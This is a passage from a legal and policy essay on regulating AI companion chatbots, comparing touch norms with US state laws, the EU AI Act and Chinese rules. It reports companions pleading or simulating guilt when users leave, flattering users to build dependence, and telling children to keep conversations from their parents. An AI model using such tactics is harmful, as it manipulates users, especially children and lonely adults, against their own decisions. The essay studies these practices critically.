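Free speech protections therefore rule out some limits and favour those that leave the decision to the recipient, which are also the limits most like norms for touch. These protections restrain only governments, so a company or an app store can adopt a rule against guilt-tripping even if a legislature could not impose one.

### Precedents closer to companions

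Lawyers can look for limits in several fields that are better established than the ethics of robot touch.

The law of battery explains why contact can be wrong even when it does no harm, and judges have long experience with its exceptions. But it covers only physical contact, and courts usually apply it after the event. The engineers of hugging robots had to decide in advance how a robot would detect that someone wanted to stop, and makers of AI companions have to do the same.

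The law of undue influence deals better with dependence. Courts in England and other common-law countries can undo a gift or contract that one person obtained by abusing another's trust. If the relationship was one of trust and the transaction needs explaining, the stronger party may have to show that the weaker one decided freely, for instance after independent advice. In Allcard v Skinner (1887), a woman had given her property to the head of a religious sisterhood whose rules restricted members' access to outside advice. The Court of Appeal would have let her recover what remained if she had not waited about six years after leaving to claim it. She had given the property willingly, and the court did not need to find that anyone had deceived her.

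The same reasoning would apply if a companion character asked a user to buy an expensive subscription during a tender moment. However, undue influence covers transactions, and many companion users stand to lose time, sleep or the company of other people. Norms for touch apply to the contact itself, whether or not anyone pays.

Therapists have duties that no norm for robot touch includes. The American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids sex with current clients even if they agree, and it tells psychologists to end therapy when a client clearly no longer needs it. A company that relies on subscriptions has the opposite incentive. Huntington offers a sensible test for when professional duties should apply. States regulate people who sell mental health advice to the public, but not a friend who gives it. Under this test, chatbots marketed as therapy would be regulated. The ethics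 code is a poor fit for a companion sold as a girlfriend, because it forbids what the company is selling. Touch norms are more useful here, since they allow intimacy and govern how it starts and stops.

Rules against deceptive interface design are the most practical way to police how companion apps handle cancellation, because a regulator can count the clicks it takes to leave without any theory of emotion. But a click count won't show whether a character pleads with the user not to cancel. The release rule for hugging robots covers this case better because it treats an ordinary social signal as a control.

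None of this helps someone who leaves easily and keeps coming back. Gambling regulators have more experience with such customers. In Great Britain, the GAMSTOP scheme lets people exclude themselves from all licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they cannot cancel early. A user who keeps deleting and reinstalling a companion might welcome a similar scheme. Time limits are another option. The Congressional Research Service describes a California law on social media that set a default limit of one hour a day for minors and barred notifications to them at night and during school hours without parental consent.

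A compulsory cap on adults' companion use would be harder to justify. Money lost on a slot machine is a loss, but an hour with a companion may be the best hour of a lonely person's day, and the trials so far have not identified a safe dose. Gambling controls also focus on people who have lost control or may lose it, while touch norms protect even people with no compulsion, such as someone who simply wants to go to bed.

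The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) collects further proposals, including product liability, regulation of therapy chatbots as medical devices and licences for AI engineers. Unlike touch norms, product liability would compensate people for foreseeable harm. But someone suing over a defective product generally has to prove an injury, and a user whose companion ignores a goodbye may have suffered only brief irritation.

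### The limits that remain

The surviving argument is narrower than the original because it does not rely on bodily invasion or treat emotional influence as wrong in itself. Its first premise is that people should be able to decide who comes emotionally close to them and for how long, except in emergencies and for minor, customary contact. The second is that affectionate touch and an AI companion's affection are both forms of closeness that a company can shape for its own benefit. The company should therefore let companion users control how closeness starts, what kind it is and when it ends, just as a robot's maker owes that control to the people the robot touches.

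| Matter | Limit for all users | Additional limit for children and adults who lack capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a conversation | A clear goodbye ends it, with no plea or hook | Turning away or putting the device down also ends it |
| Unprompted messages | None until the user chooses the kinds and hours | None, except practical reminders that a parent or carer has arranged |
| Changes of register | A plain question before sexual content begins | No sexual content for children; an independent assessment of capacity for adults |
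| Claims of need or hurt | None in reply to a real goodbye or cancellation | None at all |
| Identity | A truthful answer to a sincere question about whether it is human | Reminders in words that the person can understand |
| Purchases | A price shown outside the fiction | Approval by someone who does not profit from the sale |
| Leaving for good | Charges and messages stop when the user asks | A planned ending, with human company |

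Adults can relax several of the limits in the middle column, for example by asking for surprise messages or a jealous character. But the company must still respect a real goodbye, because otherwise the user could not withdraw that permission. The limits in the right-hand column must stay even if the user objects, since they exist for people who cannot judge what they would be giving up.

The right-hand column should not apply to capable adults who find it hard to refuse because they are lonely or strongly attached. They would benefit more from tools that help them carry out their own decisions, such as a period of self-exclusion or a few days to reverse a large purchase. A company could identify these users only by monitoring their private conversations more closely, so it should offer the same tools to everyone. Children are easier to protect when a parent or school sets up the product.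 When a teenager downloads it alone, the stricter limits depend on some kind of age check.

The comparison with touch helps least when a company has tuned a companion's warmth to bring people back. Such a companion may let users leave without protest and send only the messages they have requested. The concern about unnoticed persuasion would justify requiring the company to disclose what it tested for, but not capping warmth for adults who know this and still want to talk.

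## Limits already adopted for AI companions

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on AI companions, and the European Union and China have their own rules. Almost all the American limits on companions' emotional behaviour, such as pleading when a user says goodbye, protect only minors. Adults have gained little more than the right to know that their companion is a machine.

### The first state laws

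New York's first law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) followed in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that can give human-like answers, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so a general-purpose chatbot can fit the definition even if its maker did not intend it as a companion.

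Under SB 243, a company must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always make that disclosure, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or encouraging sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

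Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve states require disclosure and a suicide protocol. Ten of the laws add protections for minors, all except Rhode Island's law and New York's first. Those two laws and Hawaii's are in effect, and the other nine start in 2027. Connecticut goes further than most by barring a company from offering a companion to minors if it could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions, whatever precautions it takes.

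### California's second law

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's rules for minors with much more detailed ones. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), includes default settings that only a parent can change. They turn off push notifications, limit a child to one hour per session and two hours per day, and stop the chatbot from drawing on earlier conversations. For children aged 16 and 17, the chatbot can draw on earlier conversations if the company builds in safeguards.

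The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from doing any of 14 things with a child. These include expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going, discouraging breaks, and suggesting that the child needs to return often. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue.

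Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a phone's operating system will usually pass the user's age bracket to the app. A website without that signal will need another method, such as estimating age from the user's face. A user's own statement of age will not be enough under the state's proposed regulations.

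SB 1119 deletes California's old rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements do not start until 1 July. Under these dates, the state will have almost no companion rules specific to minors for six months. For chatbots already on the market, companies have until 1 January 2029 to complete a first independent audit, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably covers most makers of dedicated companion apps.

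### New York's list of unsafe features

New York's second law bars a companion from seeming to be one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that a company may not provide to minors. Several concern dangers that few people would defend, such as promoting suicide or encouraging secrecy. Others are what makes a companion appealing:

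- suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions
- implying a personal relationship with the user
- offering personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattering the user
- raising the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a prompt
- using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before

According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the sponsor's memo cites, as a reason for the law, chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside, using the child's attachment and guilt to prolong the conversation. The law has no separate rule about goodbyes, but such a display would break its bans on simulated emotion and emotional appeals.

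Those bans also cover much behaviour unrelated to leaving. If a 16-year-old asks a chatbot which of two poems it prefers, they forbid the chatbot from framing its answer as its opinion. Norms for touch permit closeness, so they offer more support for the part of the law that the memo describes than for the ban on opinions.

The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the return of profits and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Individuals cannot sue under the law, though the first draft, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have let them. The draft would also have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". The final text is stricter on flattery, which the draft barred only when it took priority over the user's safety.

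### Rules about goodbyes

Washington and Oregon have passed laws, both effective in January 2027, that address AI companions that discourage users from leaving. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. One such technique is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, spend less time with the companion or delete an account. Others include excessive praise meant to create attachment and reminders to come back for companionship.

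Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a similar rule, which covers any other attempt to arouse guilt or sympathy in a minor who wants to leave. It also forbids systems of rewards or affirmations intended to maximise the time a minor spends with the companion.

These clauses cover the cruder farewell tactics well, but the most effective tactic, promising one more thing to say, works through curiosity rather than guilt. Oregon's leaving clause does not obviously cover it. Washington's might, because its list of techniques is not exhaustive and separately bars statements designed to discourage breaks. California's rule about breaks might too. A hugging robot should open its arms when someone lets go, but no state requires a companion to end the conversation when the user says goodbye.

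### Europe and China

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act protects adults as well as children, but sets a high threshold. Since February 2025, it has banned purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if the techniques cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban would not cover a single plea that delays bedtime by a minute, but it might cover a companion that isolated someone from their family over several months. A regulator would still have to connect the harm to the technique.

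A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it too applies only if the harm is significant. It could protect a person with dementia, whom the American rules for minors do not cover. Loneliness is not listed, though a lawyer could argue that severe isolation is a social situation. The Act also requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

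The Digital Fairness Act that the European Commission has been preparing would deal with manipulative interfaces and addictive design, and could apply below that threshold. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026, but the proposal would not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text. In November 2025, the Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent.

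In 2025, Italy's data protection regulator fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis, giving users inadequate information and failing to check their ages. The fine shows that regulators can apply existing law to companion companies, but it set no limit on what Replika may say to a lonely adult.

China's rules come closest to the release rule for hugging robots. Its internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final version took effect in July 2026. The draft required providers of emotional companionship to offer a convenient way out and to stop when any user, including an adult, asked to leave, for example by pressing a button or typing a keyword. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred providers from making dependence or the replacement of human contact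 a design goal. Minors could use emotional companionship only with a guardian's explicit consent, and the draft included special protections for older users, such as a ban on simulating their relatives. It also called for training data that reflected official socialist values, but a legislature elsewhere could copy the exit rule without that requirement.

### Action by the US government

The US federal government has mostly investigated AI companions and debated limits on them. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. The orders were for a study and imposed no new limits. A month later, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Congress was still doing little to regulate AI in late October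 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a federal law that would override state AI laws but exempt those on child safety. If Congress passed such a law, the few state rules that protect adult users of AI companions would be more likely to be overridden than the rules for children.

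### Five touch norms and the laws

The table compares the laws with five norms from the touch literature. "In part" means a law bars some conduct that would break the norm but does not require companies to follow it fully. The row for China is based on the draft.

| Law | Ask first | Say who is acting | Stop on request | Protect those who cannot refuse | Respect local custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
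| New York, first law | No | Everyone | No | No | No |
| New York, S9051B | Minors, in part | Minors | Minors, in part | Minors | No |
| California, SB 243 and SB 1119 | Minors, through a parent | All minors, and adults who would be misled | Minors, in part | Minors | Minors, in part |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Minors, in part | Everyone | Minors, in part | Minors | No |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | No | All minors, and adults who would be misled | Minors, in part | Minors | No |
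| EU AI Act | No | Everyone, unless obvious | Only if significant harm is likely | People vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation | No |
| China | Minors, through a guardian | Everyone | Everyone | Minors and older people | Official values only |

Identity is the best protected of the five norms, although the laws protect only part of it. They require a company to say that the character is a machine, but not to explain why it sent a particular message. A company can therefore still send "I missed you" to an adult because a test showed that the message brings people back.

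The limits adopted so far give permission much less protection, and only for minors. Among the state laws, California's default setting for notifications is the clearest example of requiring permission first, but the permission comes from the parent, and notifications to adults are unaffected. The default is also the closest these laws come to regulating touch, since Barrow and Haggard count a phone's vibration as digital touch.

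No law requires companies to adapt to users' customs, but the wording of some laws allows courts to take them into account. California bars praise that is "disproportionate to the context", so a court could consider what counts as ordinary politeness in a given language or family. New York's ban on flattery has no such qualifier.

### What is left for adults

Suppose a woman in Seattle and her 15-year-old son each say goodnight to a companion app, and each character replies that it will be lonely all night. From January 2027, the reply to the son will breach Washington's law if the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it and either knows his age or aims the app at minors. The law will still allow the same reply to his mother, although the company must remind her at the start and every three hours that the companion is not human, and take reasonable measures to stop it from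 claiming to be human. The law's suicide protocol requirement also covers her.

In New York, a company must withhold the twelve features from every user until it has established that the user is not a minor. Adults who pass the age check therefore lose their protection from a companion that pleads or flatters. Adults should be able to choose an affectionate character, but it is odd that the choice depends on proving their age. A setting would let them choose without providing a document or a photograph.

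The state laws protect adults who lack capacity least, because the rules for minors depend only on age. Oregon's law also excludes software that operates solely to support resident care in a facility, so it might not cover the robot whose removal distressed the retired teacher in the care home.

General consumer law can protect people whom the companion laws leave out, but only after the harm has happened. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. These claims are still unproven. The comparison with touch supports seven limits for all users. American adults have one of them, a truthful answer about whether they are talking to a human, and only Washington's law clearly guarantees that answer when they ask.

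### Robots and talking toys

None of the state companion laws described here regulates how a machine touches someone. They define companions by conversation, so a plush animal with a chatbot inside can count as one. The law then applies to what it may say to a child, but not to how long it may hold her. Paro, the robotic seal, falls outside these definitions because it does not talk.

The exemptions for household devices are less clear. California and Washington exempt a voice assistant only if it neither sustains a relationship nor produces outputs likely to arouse emotion. Oregon sets no such condition for stand-alone devices that work as a speaker and voice interface, so a toymaker could try to claim that exemption. New York's attorney general, by contrast, can add any design feature that simulates companionship to the list of unsafe features, and might one day add a talking toy's hug.

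Other laws also apply to robots, including the law of battery and product safety rules for machines that injure people. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, also requires manufacturers to consider the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. This requirement is closer to the concerns of the touch literature, but the regulation does not require a robot to ask before it touches someone.

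### The critics and the replies

The most persuasive complaint about New York's law is that it is vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa repeats one of the organisation's examples, in which a chatbot tells a child that it is proud of her for confiding in it. A court could see that as kindness or as illegal flattery. The law applies to outputs "at any point" in an interaction, so a single sentence might violate it.

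The memory rule has a worse flaw. In another of the organisation's examples, a child tells a chatbot she has a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The rule might stop the chatbot from using what she told it to warn her. California avoided this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its memory limit. New York's attorney general can issue regulations to carry out the law. Clear guidance on safety information would be a sensible start, though an amendment would be more secure.

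Industry groups think the law covers too much. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for changes that would limit the protections to children under 13, arguing that a 16-year-old researching a school project needs different treatment from a 7-year-old playing games. That argument supports graduated rules, which California has to some extent adopted for memory, but it is a poor reason to give 16-year-olds only the protection adults get. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft would cover educational and research tools. The final text exempts research and technical assistants only if they cannot respond on other topics, so an ordinary chatbot that helps with homework is still covered.

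Free-speech objections may matter more. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says that New York's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. In early November, Brinsa still described a lawsuit as a future possibility. On the principle discussed earlier, the bans on opinions, flattery and implied friendship look most vulnerable to challenge because they restrict what the chatbot says. California's session limits should be easier to defend, since parents can change them and the child can have the same conversation later. The goodbye rules in Washington and Oregon fall somewhere in between. They depend on the user's wish to leave, which makes them easier to defend, but they forbid particular expressions of emotion instead of only requiring the companion to stop.

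Defenders of the laws reply that these address a method of influence more than a point of view. In Government Technology, the researcher Alexis Hiniker describes transcripts in which chatbots told children they did not have to tell their parents and could just talk to the chatbot. She worries most about techniques that build emotional dependence and keep users as long as possible. Her concerns are a good reason to protect children from secrecy and pressure, but they do not justify every item on New York's list.

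The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, DC, argues that bans are ineffective and objects to mandatory age checks. A determined teenager can borrow an adult's account or find a foreign app, and age checks require every adult to give up some privacy so that a company can identify children. Both are real problems, but a default that some teenagers evade still protects those who don't try to evade it, as a rule against selling alcohol to teenagers does.

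How much privacy users lose in an age check depends on the method. New York requires companies to delete age-check data immediately in most cases. Until the state's rules on methods take effect, companies must also offer a method that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. California relies first on the age bracket from the user's device. ITIF itself has proposed a similar approach, a flag that parents could set on a child's device. The privacy objection is strongest for adults who use a browser and would have to submit a face scan to talk to a character they could previously reach without one.

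Other critics consider the laws too weak and blame the industry's influence over their wording and exemptions. The Answer Detroit cites an estimate by Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group, that technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million lobbying against California's proposals in the first six months of the 2025 session. The legislature also weakened SB 1119 before passing it. According to earlier summaries preserved by CalMatters (2026), the bill once included punitive damages and a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk, but the final law contains neither. The lobbying and the changes to the bill fit the critics' account, but they do not show who wrote those changes, and legislators also drop provisions because they are unworkable.

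Outsiders other than companies also help with drafting. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill* says the senator developed S9051 with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, whose head later called it the strongest law of its kind in the country. The better safeguard is to compare each exemption with the reason for the rule. An exemption for a customer service bot that can discuss only parcels is easy to justify, but Oregon's exemption for care software is not, because people in care homes are among those who find it hardest to refuse.
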